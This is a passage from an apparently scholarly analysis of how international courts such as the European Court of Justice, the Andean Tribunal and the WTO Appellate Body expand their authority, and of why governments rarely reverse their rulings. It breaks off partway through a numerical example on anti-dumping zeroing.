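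The Polish case is a poor test of whether supremacy can overcome serious constitutional objections, because the tribunal's standing was in doubt. The Court also held that the tribunal was not an independent tribunal established by law. In December 2015, parliament had filled three seats to which other judges had already been lawfully elected, and the procedure for choosing the tribunal's president a year later had broken Polish rules. Jaraczewski and Pech (2026), in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, wonder whether it was a mistake to treat the decisions of such a body as judgments.

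In 2026 the struggle over Poland's constitutional tribunal was mainly about who sits on it. In September, tribunal officials were criminally charged with keeping out newly chosen judges (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges*, 2026). The European Commission backed the Polish parliament's right to appoint the judges (Euronews, *EU Commission*, 2026), and by early November the tribunal was returning to work (Lesser, *Konflikt um höchstes Gericht in Polen*, 2026). Its authority remains in dispute, and the government and the right-wing president each claim to be defending the rule of law. Szczerbiak warns of a lasting legal dualism, in which Poles accept or reject a court's decisions according to their political allegiance (*What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, 2026).

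The European Court of Justice has continued to extend its reach. In a case against Hungary, it held for the first time that a state can breach the Union's founding values themselves, not only the specific laws that express them. SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026), an analysis from a Swedish research institute, welcomes the high threshold the judges set, which only serious and systemic violations of fundamental rights can meet. The Court also still applies supremacy in routine cases. Matevžič's *Bukla (C-26/25)* (2026) treats a recent judgment on Hungarian immigration law as the latest to reinforce the doctrine. The Hungarian system allows security agencies to declare a foreigner a danger on the basis of secret files, and their opinion binds the immigration authority. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has fought this system for seven years, partly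 through litigation. In 1963 the judges relied on private parties to be vigilant about breaches, and organisations of this kind now often fill that role.

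## Who drives expansion: litigants' demand or judges' ambition

A court cannot start a case. Before the European Court of Justice could announce direct effect, an importer had to contest a customs bill, a Dutch tribunal had to refer questions to Luxembourg, and lawyers had to argue that the treaty gave private persons rights. Four judges then had to agree. Scholars disagree about whether the people using the court or its judges mattered more. If expansion comes from judges who want power, governments can limit it by choosing judges carefully and keeping ways to punish them. If it comes from the people who use the court, the judges' character matters less, and an AI enforcer with no wish for power might still expand its mandate because people kept asking it to.

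### Two hypotheses

According to the ambition hypothesis, judges seek power by nature, and extend the law and their own authority over it wherever nobody stops them. Alter and Helfer find this assumption behind most theories of international courts. Some of these theories emphasize opportunity, and predict more expansion if private parties can start cases and governments cannot block a case by withholding consent, because the court then has a steady supply of disputes. Others emphasize restraint, and predict less where governments can easily rewrite the rules, deny judges a second term or leave the treaty.

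The demand hypothesis holds that judges normally apply the law fairly straightforwardly and become expansionist only when litigants, national judges and officials ask for it and help secure compliance. Lawsuits alone are not enough. For example, an importer who sues over a tariff gets a refund only if someone in the importing country is willing to order or pay it. A compliance constituency is the officials, judges, lawyers or groups inside a state who want a ruling obeyed and can help make that happen.

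Suppose two courts have the same access rules, a similar flow of cases and the same exposure to punishment. If judges' ambition drives expansion, the two should expand about equally. If litigants' demand drives it, the court with more support should expand more, and each court should expand most in the fields where it has support.

### The Andean Tribunal

In 1969 Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru set out to build a common market with institutions copied largely from the European Community, but without a court. Lawsuits in Colombia soon raised doubts about whether Andean rules prevailed over national law, and in 1984 the governments established the Andean Tribunal of Justice, modelled on the European Court of Justice. Alter and Helfer treat the two courts as a natural experiment and compare roughly the first twenty-five years of each.

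| | European Court, 1960–1985 | Andean Tribunal, 1984–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings on states' noncompliance | 305 | 85 |
| Preliminary rulings | 1,808 | 1,338 |
| Judges' terms | Six years, renewable repeatedly | Six years, renewable once |
| Changing the court's jurisdiction | Unanimous treaty amendment | Unanimous treaty amendment |
| Sanctions for ignoring a ruling | None in this period | Retaliation by other members |

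The drafters of the Andean treaty knew how the European Court had used its own treaty to expand its authority, and they tried to limit their judges' power. Until 1996 the Tribunal could not consider the facts of a case that a national court referred to it, and private parties could not bring a state before it. The governments then relaxed both limits. They went further than Europe by letting a private party sue a state directly if the Andean secretariat refused to do so. The two courts are therefore easiest to compare after 1996.

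Alter and Helfer coded all 1,338 preliminary rulings, closely read those that broke new ground, and interviewed more than forty lawyers, judges and officials. They found a busy court that mostly left governments' discretion alone. In its first preliminary ruling, in 1987, the Tribunal declared Andean law supreme, although the case involved no conflict with national law. But the member states had said the same in a 1980 declaration, and the treaty's negotiators had assumed that the European doctrines would apply. On other points the Tribunal claimed less authority than the European court it was modeled on. It let states keep legislating in fields that Andean law covered, provided they did not obstruct an Andean rule, and it did not infer unwritten powers for Andean institutions.

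The closest parallel to *Van Gend en Loos* is a dispute over aluminium that Reynolds Aluminum first brought to the Tribunal in 1987. The Tribunal rejected the case because private parties had no right to sue. The dispute returned in 1990 as a preliminary reference. The company argued that the founding treaty froze existing tariffs between the members, as the Dutch importer had argued in 1962. Colombia replied that the governments had in effect amended the treaty by later adopting a trade programme with a list of exempted products. The Tribunal agreed with Colombia. When the dispute returned in 1993, the judges described three sets of rules that might apply and left the national court to choose among them. Colombia could point to a list of exemptions and the Dutch government could not, so the Tribunal's agreement with Colombia may reflect either deference or the difference between the texts.

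A dispute over Colombia's alcohol monopoly presented the Andean Tribunal with a case like *Costa v ENEL*. In May 1998 Colombia's Constitutional Court held that a national law still applied even if it conflicted with Andean law. Six months later the Tribunal found that the monopoly itself was lawful but that municipal rules discriminated against imports. A litigant then asked another Colombian court, the Consejo de Estado, to strike the rules down, and that court consulted the Tribunal. The Tribunal repeated what the law required. Unlike the European Court, which had told Italian judges in *Simmenthal* to set aside conflicting national law, it did not tell the Colombian judges to set aside the municipal rules. The litigant lost, and Colombia stayed in breach. Alter and Helfer suspect that the Tribunal held back because it feared that national judges would refuse.

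### The exception for patents and trademarks

The Tribunal was bold in one field, intellectual property. *Legal Integration in the Andes* (Alter and Helfer, 2011) reports that all but 35 of the Tribunal's preliminary rulings concern this field, and that 1,285 began as challenges to an agency's decision on registering a trademark, patent or similar right. In 1996 Ecuador defended a treaty with the United States that protected medicines still in development, citing an Andean clause that allowed members to "strengthen" intellectual property rights through their own treaties. The Tribunal held that strengthening the Andean rules did not include contradicting them. In 2001 it ruled that Andean law prevailed even over WTO agreements.

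The Tribunal had support in intellectual property that it lacked in other areas of law. Governments had reorganised their patent and trademark agencies in the 1990s, staffed them with lawyers trained in Europe and the United States, and let them fund themselves from registration fees. The agencies needed guidance on a new and technical body of law, so they encouraged references to the Tribunal. They used its rulings in their own decisions and also influenced what it decided.

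This contrast supports the demand hypothesis more strongly than the contrast between continents does, because it involves the same judges and the same treaty. But intellectual property also had the most detailed Andean legislation and nearly all the cases, so judges seeking power would have found most of their opportunities there. The Tribunal was sometimes assertive in other fields too. In 2005, for example, it held that only the Andean secretariat, not a government, could decide whether an emergency justified departing from the common external tariff.

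A case about pesticides is harder to explain by judges' ambition alone. A former lawyer for the secretariat brought it in 2003, hoping for a ruling that would make Colombia strengthen its health protections, but the Tribunal only described the registration procedures. It had an opportunity to expand its authority and a litigant who wanted it to, but no agency or group of judges was ready to carry out a bolder ruling.

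### What else differed between the regions

Alter and Helfer compared courts of nearly the same design, but most other conditions differed. In 1958 roughly a quarter of French, Italian and German trade was with other members of the Community, and by 1972 that share had reached between 40 and 60 per cent. Trade within the Andean group started at 3 per cent of the members' total and peaked at about 10 per cent in 2002. Europe also had far more common legislation, which gave litigants more rules to invoke. Alter and Helfer doubt that trade explains the difference, because European governments in the 1960s and 1970s did not obviously regard integration as vital to their economies. That answers the claim that trade made governments want a bold court, but not the claim that more trade produces more disputes, which give judges more chances to be bold.

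Political instability is a weaker explanation. The Andean countries went through coups and economic crises, but other Latin American courts, including the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and Colombia's Constitutional Court, expanded the law under the same conditions.

A more serious difference is that states could in theory leave either organisation, but were unlikely to do so in Europe, while Chile left the Andean group in 1976 and Venezuela left in 2006. Although neither left because of the Tribunal, judges who wanted power would have had reason to be more careful in the Andes, so the Andean judges' modesty does not prove that they lacked ambition.

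Alter and Helfer also measured the two courts differently. They coded the Andean rulings themselves but relied mostly on earlier scholarship for the European Court, and that scholarship concentrates on its boldest judgments. Andean judges also started with supremacy and direct effect largely established, so they had less authority left to claim. The comparison shows convincingly that access rules and a full docket are not enough to make a court expansionist, but two courts are too few to show that the Andean court was less expansionist because it lacked a compliance constituency.

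### Trade, references and self-interest in Europe

The best-known account of Europe combines the two hypotheses. *Europe Before the Court* (Burley and Mattli 1993) revived neofunctionalism, a theory of the 1950s and 1960s in which integration in one field creates pressure for integration in the next. On this account, the Court in Luxembourg, private litigants, lawyers and lower national courts all pursued their own interests through Community law. Governments left them alone because the argument took place in legal language, which masked the politics. This worked only as long as the lawyers kept law visibly separate from politics. National courts referred 9 cases in 1968 and 119 in 1978, which Burley and Mattli cite as a sign of the system's growth. This growth came after *Van Gend en Loos* and *Costa*, so it may be a result of those doctrines but cannot have caused them.

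In a 1998 statistical study, Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell traced litigants' demand to trade. They argued that firms trading across borders run into national rules and sue over them, which supplies the Court with the references from which it makes law. Two economists objected that the data could not show whether trade drove litigation or litigation drove trade. Stone Sweet (2005) described traders, litigators, judges and lawmakers as parts of one self-sustaining system. If trade, legislation and rulings rise together, correlations between them cannot identify what started the rise. Alter and Helfer point out that Stone Sweet and Brunell never claimed that trade explains the Court's boldest rulings.

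### The Commission's lawyers and their network

The best evidence on those rulings is in archives. Rasmussen (2012), in *Establishing a Constitutional Practice of European Law*, traced them to the Commission's Legal Service and its head, Michel Gaudet. Gaudet had worked for the coal and steel community since the early 1950s and wanted its court to become something like the US Supreme Court. He cared more about persuading the judges to read the treaty in light of its federal aims than about winning any particular case. But for years the Court rarely used the method he recommended, and national courts largely ignored Community law. In 1957 a committee of eminent professors rejected his theory that the Community was more than an international organisation.

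After 1958 Gaudet tried to build the audience he lacked. Lawyers in the member states were forming associations for European law, and in 1961 these associations founded a federation called FIDE. The Commission agreed to pay its basic running costs in return for reports on legal questions. The Dutch association was the most useful, because the Dutch constitution already gave priority to treaty rules that bound individuals. In November 1961 the association began to list the treaty articles that might bind individuals. In May 1962 the Dutch supreme court held that the European Court should decide which ones did. Two of the Dutch court's judges belonged to the association, and one of them drafted the ruling. L. F. D. Ter Kuile, another member, then argued *Van Gend en Loos* before the customs tribunal.

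Gaudet saw the chance at once and gave the commissioners a paper with three ways to read the treaty. Two would have left its enforcement largely to governments. The commissioners chose the third, under which clear treaty articles had effect in national courts and prevailed over national law. The Court accepted in 1963 that such articles had effect in national courts, and in 1964 that they prevailed over national law. Rasmussen relied mainly on Gaudet's own papers, which may exaggerate his role, but the Legal Service's brief survives and contains the main arguments of both judgments.

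In *The 'Van Gend en Loos moment'* (2015), the political sociologist Antoine Vauchez shows that the people who asked for the rulings had close ties to the judges who gave them. He reports that about 300 legal professionals attended FIDE's founding congress, including judges of the Court and their clerks. A few days before the 1963 judgment, Judge Robert Lecourt's clerk, an active member of FIDE, drew attention in print to the "huge interest" of a positive answer. Within weeks of the judgment, Lecourt praised it in *Le Monde*, and colleagues, clerks, Gaudet and Ter Kuile praised it in journals and lectures.

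Their help mattered because the judgment was less decisive than its reputation suggests. Pierre Pescatore, an expert on Community law, gave a long paper on the Court's case law that April and did not mention the case. The judgment had not declared Community law supreme over national law, yet the Court's president soon wrote that the judges would presumably have done so if anyone had asked. Vauchez found people with similar aims who all claimed to know what the Court had really meant, but no sign of a plan.

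The litigants in *Costa* also had their own aims. Flaminio Costa was a lawyer and shareholder with an unpaid bill of 1,925 lire. His partner in the case, the law professor Giangaleazzo Stendardi, had written in 1958 that someone would have to bring a lawsuit to get a European ruling on supremacy. Both men wanted more than the European Court gave them, as did the judge in Milan, who held in 1966 that the nationalisation broke a treaty article that the European Court had said private persons could not rely on.

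### Lawyers who did the judges' work

References also depend on national judges. *The Ghostwriters* (Pavone 2022) argues that most lower-court judges did not want the power European law gave them to set aside statutes and escape their own superiors. Scholars had long assumed that this power made them eager to send references. Lawyers overcame the judges' reluctance by finding clients willing to break national laws that conflicted with European law, lobbying judges about their duty to apply European law, and writing hundreds of the references that judges then sent to Luxembourg under their own names.

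The evidence comes from court archives, a dataset of thousands of lawsuits and hundreds of interviews in Italy, France and Germany. Pavone's *Renouncing Power and Resisting Change*, a chapter of the same book, draws on conversations with 134 judges. Two of them, on the court of appeal in Bari, had faced a case on which Italy's highest civil court and the European Court had taken opposite positions. They could have asked the European Court for a ruling that would have bound the higher Italian court. Instead they dismissed the appeal as inadmissible, using a procedural filter they almost never applied, because otherwise they would have had to write "a treatise on EU law". Judges avoided asking for such rulings partly because of the workload and partly because they knew too little about European law. The governing council of the Italian judiciary held its first course on the subject in 1993,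 and in a 2011 survey of more than 6,000 European judges, three-fifths said they did not know how to refer a question to the European Court.

Most of these interviews took place half a century after the founding cases, and judges may remember or describe their motives selectively. Some scholars also still defend the view that judges were seeking power. *Judicial empowerment expanded*, for example, applies it to more courts and more legal tools than the earlier studies did. Pavone and Kelemen (2019), in *The Evolving Judicial Politics of European Integration*, offer a way to reconcile some of the findings. They argue that any power lower courts gained gave higher courts a reason to reassert control, so the effect faded.

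Alter and Helfer attributed the Andean Tribunal's restraint partly to the passivity of national judges. But if most European judges were also passive, as Pavone found, the more important difference is that Europe had lawyers who did the judges' work for them. The Andes had only a few such lawyers, including Germán Cavelier, a former Colombian foreign ministry official who brought the Tribunal's first case, and no organisation connected them.

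### What demand explains and what ambition explains

Litigants' demand explains where expansion takes hold. It explains why the Tribunal was bold about patents and timid about alcohol, and why the case that established direct effect came from the Netherlands. It explains the outcome of that case in 1963 less well. Gaudet had been making much the same argument since 1954, but he won only after two new judges had joined the Court, and then by a single vote. FIDE was also new, but so narrow a majority makes it hard to leave the judges' own views out of the explanation.

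Those views did not necessarily reflect a wish for power. Trabucchi's memorandum to the other judges was mainly about protecting individuals. Lecourt belonged to a committee that campaigned for a united Europe. Charles de Gaulle's government nominated him anyway, as a favour to a political friend, which suggests it expected little of the Court. Two months before *Van Gend en Loos*, the Court had also narrowed the right of private persons to bring cases to it directly, an odd step for judges who simply wanted more cases. But the judgment about the Dutch tariff would have been much the same whether the judges believed in a united Europe or wanted a powerful court.

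Restraint is just as hard to interpret, because a judge who wants power but expects national courts to disobey will write modest rulings, and so will a judge who is content with a modest role. Alter and Helfer allow for this when they conclude that ambition may be necessary for expansion but is not sufficient. Their evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the stronger claim that judges do not naturally seek power.

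Litigants' demand also depends on the court. Andean lawyers told Alter and Helfer that they doubted the Tribunal would welcome inventive arguments, so they had little reason to make any. European judges, by contrast, went to conferences and told lawyers how much could follow from the Court's latest ruling. Some people worked both inside and outside the Court. Nicola Catalano worked in the Legal Service in the 1950s, proposed the preliminary reference procedure as a negotiator for Italy, and sat on the Court until 1962. He then led the Italian association for European law and defended the new doctrines in print.

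## Reversal thresholds: why states rarely overturn a ruling they dislike

Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany argued against direct effect in *Van Gend en Loos* and lost. They could have proposed a treaty amendment to undo the doctrine, but all six member states would have had to agree. The reversal threshold is the share of parties that must agree before new rules can overturn a ruling. When it is high, a court needs the support of very few governments to keep a new doctrine in force.

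### The joint-decision trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why the European Community kept policies that almost everyone considered failures. His main example was the Common Agricultural Policy, which kept food prices far above the world level and left taxpayers paying to store and dispose of the surplus. He compared it with programmes that the German federal government ran jointly with the Länder, the German states. In both systems, central decisions depended directly on the consent of the member governments, which had to be unanimous or nearly so.

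Scharpf pointed out that a unanimity rule protects governments from a policy they dislike only when the policy is first decided. Before a common policy exists, governments that fail to agree remain free to act alone, so each consents only if it expects to gain. Once the policy exists and nobody can leave, failure to agree keeps it in force. A single government that still prefers the policy can then preserve it for all the others, even if it fits new circumstances badly. Germany had accepted the common agricultural policy in exchange for a common market for its industrial goods, and had itself insisted on high prices for its farmers. By the time it understood what the subsidies would cost, it could not end them alone.

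In a joint-decision trap, a rule persists because changing it needs the consent of those who gain from it. Governments slightly loosened the trap around the European Community's farm policy in 1984, when the Community was running out of money. Raising its revenue also required unanimity, so Britain and Germany, the large net contributors, could refuse something the other members needed. The result was a fairly permissive system of milk quotas.

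Scharpf was writing about policies that governments had adopted themselves. A court can create the same trap without their consent, because its ruling stands if they fail to agree on a change. Governments that favor the new rule can then veto its removal, even if they could never have persuaded the others to adopt it.

### Five states on a line

Suppose five states have a treaty on opening their markets, and a number from 0 to 100 measures how much it demands of them. Each state has an ideal point, the number it would choose if it decided alone. The ideal points are 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. For years the states have applied the treaty at 35. Then the court rules that it requires 60.

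The ruling moves the treaty closer to what the states at 50, 65 and 80 want and further from what the states at 20 and 35 want. The three winners could not have negotiated this change, because it would have required unanimity and the two losers would have refused. Reversing the ruling also requires unanimity, so the losers cannot undo it while the winners refuse.

Whether a ruling survives depends on how many votes a reversal needs:

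| Votes needed | Rulings that stand | States that block a higher number | States that block a lower number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 20 to 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Four of five | 35 to 65 | 20 and 35 | 65 and 80 |
| Three of five | 50 only | 20, 35 and 50 | 50, 65 and 80 |

A ruling at 30 stands if overturning it requires all five states to agree, because the state at 20 rejects any increase. A four-fifths majority would overturn it, because the other four states all prefer 35. All five states would overturn a ruling at 90, because they all prefer 80.

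A simple majority can also overturn the ruling at 60, because the states at 20, 35 and 50 can agree on 50. But they cannot restore the old rule of 35, because three states prefer 60 to 35. So even the lowest threshold does not guarantee a return to the old rule.

In general, number the *n* states from the lowest ideal point to the highest, and let *k* be the number of votes needed. A ruling *r* stands if

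$$x_{n-k+1} \le r \le x_k$$

The result depends on several assumptions. The states disagree along one dimension only, and each prefers an outcome nearer its own ideal point. They vote according to their preferences, and none loses anything by proposing a change. They cannot leave the treaty or offer each other anything in return for votes. If they could make such trades, the state at 20 could secure a reversal by making concessions on another subject. If they could leave, it could threaten to do so, and the others might accept a lower number to keep it in the treaty.

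*Constitutional rigidity and judicial independence* applies similar reasoning to national courts. It argues that high courts can strike down laws with less fear of reversal when the constitution is harder to amend. Some constitutional courts have even claimed the power to review amendments.

### The thresholds in Europe and at the WTO

In the European Union, the threshold for reversing a court ruling is higher for treaties than for legislation. Reversing the Court's reading of a treaty generally takes an amendment, which any member state can veto. Reversing its reading of a directive or regulation usually takes a new law, which needs a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, currently 55 per cent of the states with 65 per cent of the population. *Political and constitutional overrides* (Larsson 2020) cites a count in which 66 per cent of the Court's cases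 involve no treaty interpretation, so the lower threshold applies to most of them.

The lower threshold can still be hard to reach, because governments and the Parliament often want different things. Nearly thirty years after his first article on the problem, Scharpf (2017) argued in *Towards a more democratic Europe* that the Court had turned the treaty's economic freedoms into constitutional limits on what member states can do, while the many vetoes in the legislative procedure prevented effective action at the European level.

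At the WTO, three quarters of the members can adopt an authoritative interpretation, which states what an agreement means and binds the adjudicator. Lamp (2025), in *Arrested norm development*, reports that they have never adopted one in the organisation's 30-year history. Nobody has formally proposed one in response to a ruling. In practice the threshold is higher, because members take all their decisions by consensus. One of the WTO's specialised councils must also recommend the interpretation first, and the interpretation must not amount to an amendment.

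Under the previous trade regime, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), any government could block a panel's report, even in a case it had lost. Since 1995, a report has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A government that dislikes an interpretation therefore needs practically all the others to join it in rejecting the report.

Some negotiators wanted this result. A draft from December 1991 gave members the authority to interpret the agreements, with majority voting as the default. Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator at the time, told Lamp that the United States and some allies feared developing countries would use votes to undo the agreements, and therefore drafted the provisions so that they "would not be usable".

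The United States later had the most reason to regret this, because of a dispute over zeroing, a method of calculating anti-dumping duties. Governments impose these duties on foreign firms that export goods below their normal value. Officials compare prices across many sales, and under zeroing they count sales above normal value as zero instead of letting them offset sales below it, which makes the duty higher. In March 2001 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, ruled against one form of zeroing in a case that India had brought against the European Communities.

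After that ruling, the United States had to offer something to get zeroing back, whereas previously its opponents would have had to offer something in exchange for a ban. A Canadian negotiator told Lamp that Canada saw no reason to spend "negotiating coin for something we already had in our pocket". The Americans believed they had already secured the right to use zeroing through concessions in the negotiations that created the WTO, and they refused to make more. In 2007 and 2008 they proposed an amendment to allow zeroing in all circumstances. The chair of the talks suggested a compromise, but a large group of members rejected it, citing the Appellate Body's rulings. The wider trade round then collapsed over agriculture.

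Trade negotiators exchange concessions all the time, so the model's assumption that states make no payments to each other does not hold at the WTO. A state could have offered concessions in return for a reversal, but a former Canadian official thought the concessions needed would have been "horrendous".

Lamp doubts that the winners' veto explains everything. In 2001 the European Communities, the United States and Canada, all major users of zeroing, agreed that the treaty allowed it, but they made no joint attempt to overturn the ruling against it. The European Communities promised to comply and said they expected other users to do the same. In Canada the timber exporters who gained from the ruling reportedly prevailed over the steel producers who lost. A reversal needs losers who are willing to fight for it, and the European Communities and Canada were not willing.

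### The Barber protocol

At Maastricht, European governments did overturn part of a court ruling on their treaty. The case concerned Douglas Barber, who had lost his job at a British insurance group at 52. The company's pension scheme gave women who lost their jobs an immediate pension from 50, but men only from 55. On 17 May 1990 the European Court of Justice held that such a pension counts as pay, so the treaty's rule of equal pay for men and women applied to it.

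Many pension schemes had different ages for men and women, and European directives had seemed to permit this. The Court therefore ruled out most claims to a pension for any time before the judgment. But it did not make clear whether a man who retired in, say, 1991 was entitled to equal treatment for his whole career or only for the work he had done since the judgment. Pension funds had not set money aside for the more generous reading, which would have cost billions of pounds in Britain alone.

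The twelve member governments were about to negotiate the Maastricht Treaty, and they settled the question in a protocol to it. Under the protocol, benefits from an occupational pension scheme do not count as pay if they come from work before 17 May 1990, except for people who had already started a claim by then. Larsson notes that the protocol limited the period the ruling covered but otherwise left its impact intact. Men and women still had to receive equal pensions for later work.

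The governments could reach the required unanimity because, as far as their votes show, none preferred the expensive reading. In the model, that reading is like a ruling at 90, outside the range any state would defend. The workers who would have gained from the expensive reading had no vote. The timing also helped, because the governments were already revising the treaty and did not need a separate conference for pensions.

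The Court adopted the same limit in a Dutch case in October 1993, a few weeks before the Maastricht Treaty entered into force. The judges may have been deferring to the governments, or they may have intended the limit from the start.

Governments used treaty changes to respond to at least two other rulings. In *Grogan* (1991), the Court classed abortion as a service under the treaty, and governments then added a protocol to protect the Irish constitution's ban. After *Kalanke* (1995) undermined a German affirmative action programme for women, the Treaty of Amsterdam expressly allowed such programmes.

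### How often legislation answers the Court

Larsson also looked for reversals where they seemed most likely. He examined the 27 rulings from 1997 to 2008 in which the Court decided in favour of deeper integration although governments with at least 30 per cent of the Council's votes had argued against it. He found that later legislation overrode seven of them at least in part.

In *Watts* (2006), for example, the Court held that Britain's health service might have to pay the full cost of hospital treatment in France, even if it was higher than at home. A 2011 directive capped the payment at what the treatment would have cost at home and gave governments more room to refuse on budgetary grounds. In *Laval* (2007), the Court limited Swedish unions' right to take action against a Latvian company that had sent workers to Sweden. It took until 2018 for a directive to make it easier for unions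 to demand more than the minimum wage, and that directive left the other disputed points alone.

Larsson's count depends on a broad definition. He calls an act a political override if it materially changes a ruling's policy impact, and a constitutional override if it contests and revises the Court's mandate. All seven overrides he counts were political. One is doubtful, because he treats a 2004 directive as nullifying *Bidar*, a 2005 judgment on support for foreign students. The study nevertheless shows that governments can sometimes limit a treaty ruling through ordinary legislation. In several cases the Court later considered the new law and did not strike it down for violating the treaty.

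None of these laws took away the Court's authority to interpret the treaty. Governments changed particular results of mandate expansion but left the enlarged mandate in place. *Grogan* is a possible exception, because its protocol removed one subject in one country from the reach of European law.

### Does the threat of reversal restrain judges?

Reversals could be rare because judges avoid rulings that would provoke them. Suppose the court in the five-state example wants the treaty to stand at 75, and a reversal needs four votes. If it rules at 75, the states at 20, 35, 50 and 65 can agree to replace the ruling with 60. If it rules at 65, the ruling stands. A court that foresees this will choose 65, and no reversal will occur. Reversals can therefore be rare whether or not the threat of reversal constrains the court.

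Researchers have tried to separate the two by comparing the Court's rulings with the written observations governments submitted beforehand. Any member government may submit observations on a preliminary reference. They show what governments want and may also indicate how they will react if they lose.

In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) statistically analysed the Court's rulings on some 3,176 legal questions. They tested whether the Court responded to the threat that governments would collectively override a ruling or that a government would refuse to obey it. They found that governments' preferences had a systematic and substantial effect on the Court's decisions.

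Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that the threat of override was not credible, and that disobedience did not paralyse the legal system, because a state that ignores European law invites new lawsuits, which give the Court more opportunities to rule. Carrubba and his co-authors defended their findings in the same issue of the journal.

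The two sides partly disagreed about what counts as an override. Stone Sweet and Brunell looked for acts that nullified a ruling, which excludes the Barber protocol because the principle of equal pensions survived. But a judge who cares about the practical result would also want to avoid a partial defeat, so a broader definition that includes partial reversals is more useful for studying whether the threat of override restrains judges.

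*Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* (Larsson and Naurin, 2016) added new data and a different argument, that judges do not know exactly how far they can go. Cautious judges therefore look for signs of an unfavourable reaction, and sometimes misread them. As a result, the threat of override influences judges, but imprecisely. This would explain why some reversals still happen, since judges with perfect foresight would never provoke one.

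The data came from a project that coded 3,845 legal questions put to the Court between 1997 and 2008. The Court had stopped publishing summaries of governments' observations in 1994, but the Swedish foreign ministry gave the researchers access to its copies. For each question, they recorded the positions of the governments, the Commission, the Advocate General and the Court. Larsson and Naurin found a strong correlation between the political signals and the rulings. They concluded that legal merit alone did not explain it and that it was consistent with the override mechanism.

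This correlation could have other causes. Governments employ good lawyers, and judges may find their arguments persuasive. *See You in Luxembourg?* (Cramér, Larsson and colleagues, 2016), a report on the same project, allows for both a legal dialogue and a strategic game. It also found that Sweden submitted the fewest observations of any country that was a member throughout the period, yet had the most success in the Court. Sweden may have intervened mainly when it expected to win, or its views may have been close to the Court's anyway.

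The evidence strongly suggests that judges take governments' views into account, but it does not establish that they do so mainly because they fear reversal. They also did not simply follow governments' wishes, since Cramér and colleagues found that the Court was clearly more favourable to deeper integration than the governments were.

### Courts as trustees

Theories of override usually treat a court as an agent, working for principals who can monitor, overrule and replace it. The rival theory treats it as a trustee, holding powers that its principals have deliberately given up. *How the European Legal System Works* (Stone Sweet and Brunell, 2012) describes the European Court as a trustee with the power to determine the scope of its own authority. On this view, governments accept a high reversal threshold because it makes their promises believable. A government will open its market more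 readily if its partners cannot easily overturn a ruling that they broke the agreement.

Stone Sweet and Brunell also have a different explanation for why rulings track governments' views. Under what they call "majoritarian activism," the Court adopts rules that most governments would accept but that a few could block under unanimity. In the five-state example, this would be a ruling at 50 when the old rule stood at 20. Judges would then read governments' observations to learn what most governments want, rather than to avoid punishment.

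Larsson's 2016 thesis, *Minoritarian Activism*, argues instead that the Court can move policy against the wishes of most governments as long as a minority supports it, and that it became powerful because governments were divided on most important issues. When governments are sufficiently united, they do act against the Court. The two accounts are compatible, since the Court may usually follow the majority even though it needs only a minority to protect its rulings.

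Rasmussen showed that the drafters of the Treaty of Rome deliberately limited the Court's powers, which weakens the claim that states chose not to control it in 1957. Later inaction does not prove consent either, because in a joint-decision trap a majority of governments could object to a doctrine and still be unable to remove it.

Decisions to give the Court more power are better evidence, because these also needed unanimity. At Maastricht, the governments that limited *Barber* also allowed the Court to fine states that ignored its judgments. By then they knew the Court had expanded its authority through direct effect and supremacy, yet they strengthened it while correcting one of its rulings. This suggests that they wanted an effective court but did not want to give up all control over it.

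The WTO fits the trustee theory less well. According to Stoler, the Americans made authoritative interpretations hard to adopt so that other governments could not rewrite the bargain by vote, not to give the judges more freedom. The members also never agreed on what kind of court they had created. The European Communities accepted the zeroing ruling as a statement of what the law required of all members, including those that had not been parties to the case. The United States regarded it as the loss of a right it had bargained for. It could not assemble the votes to reverse the rulings, so it eventually vetoed the appointment of judges, which it could do alone.

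## Precedent and gap-filling: the WTO Appellate Body and the veto that stopped it

The WTO's 1995 rules made the Appellate Body's rulings hard to block because the negotiators wanted to stop governments from obstructing them. The same rules let governments veto the appointment of judges, as the United States later did.

### The 1995 design

Under the earlier trade regime, a government could veto both the creation of a panel and the panel's report. Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, a study for the US Congress, describe how negotiators removed both vetoes. A government with a complaint must first try to settle it through consultations. If that fails, it can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members, to set up a panel. The accused government can refuse the first request, but the second succeeds automatically. Lawyers call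 this compulsory jurisdiction because a state accepts it for all future disputes when it joins.

Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law. The Dispute Settlement Body appointed the Appellate Body's seven members for four years and could reappoint them once. Three of them heard each appeal, and their report took effect unless every WTO member objected. A loser that did not change its policy within a reasonable time had to offer other trade benefits or face retaliation, such as higher duties on its exports.

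Governments used the system heavily. In testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2020), Jennifer Hillman, a former Appellate Body member, counted nearly 600 requests for consultations. The United States brought and faced more complaints than any other member. By July 2021 it had filed 124 and received 156, according to Hart and Murrill.

The negotiators also tried to limit adjudicators' powers. Article 3.2 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's agreement on disputes, provides that rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the agreements. But the same article requires adjudicators to clarify those agreements. These instructions conflict when a clause has two plausible readings, because either reading leaves one side with less than it believed it had.

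The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) comes close to treating all gap-filling as a breach of Article 3.2. An adjudicator who followed that view strictly could not decide an ambiguous case. The legal scholar Sondre Torp Helmersen argues nearly the opposite, that interpreting an agreement does not by itself add to or diminish anyone's rights. On his view, the article's ban on adding to or diminishing rights would forbid very little.

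### Zeroing in numbers

One of the longest disputes over this clause concerned zeroing, a method of calculating anti-dumping duties that the United States failed to restore through negotiations. Suppose a foreign firm sells a product at home for 100, its normal value, and makes three export sales of equal quantity at 90, 95 and 115.

| Export sale | Normal value | Export price | Difference | Difference with zeroing |
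|---|---|---|---|---|
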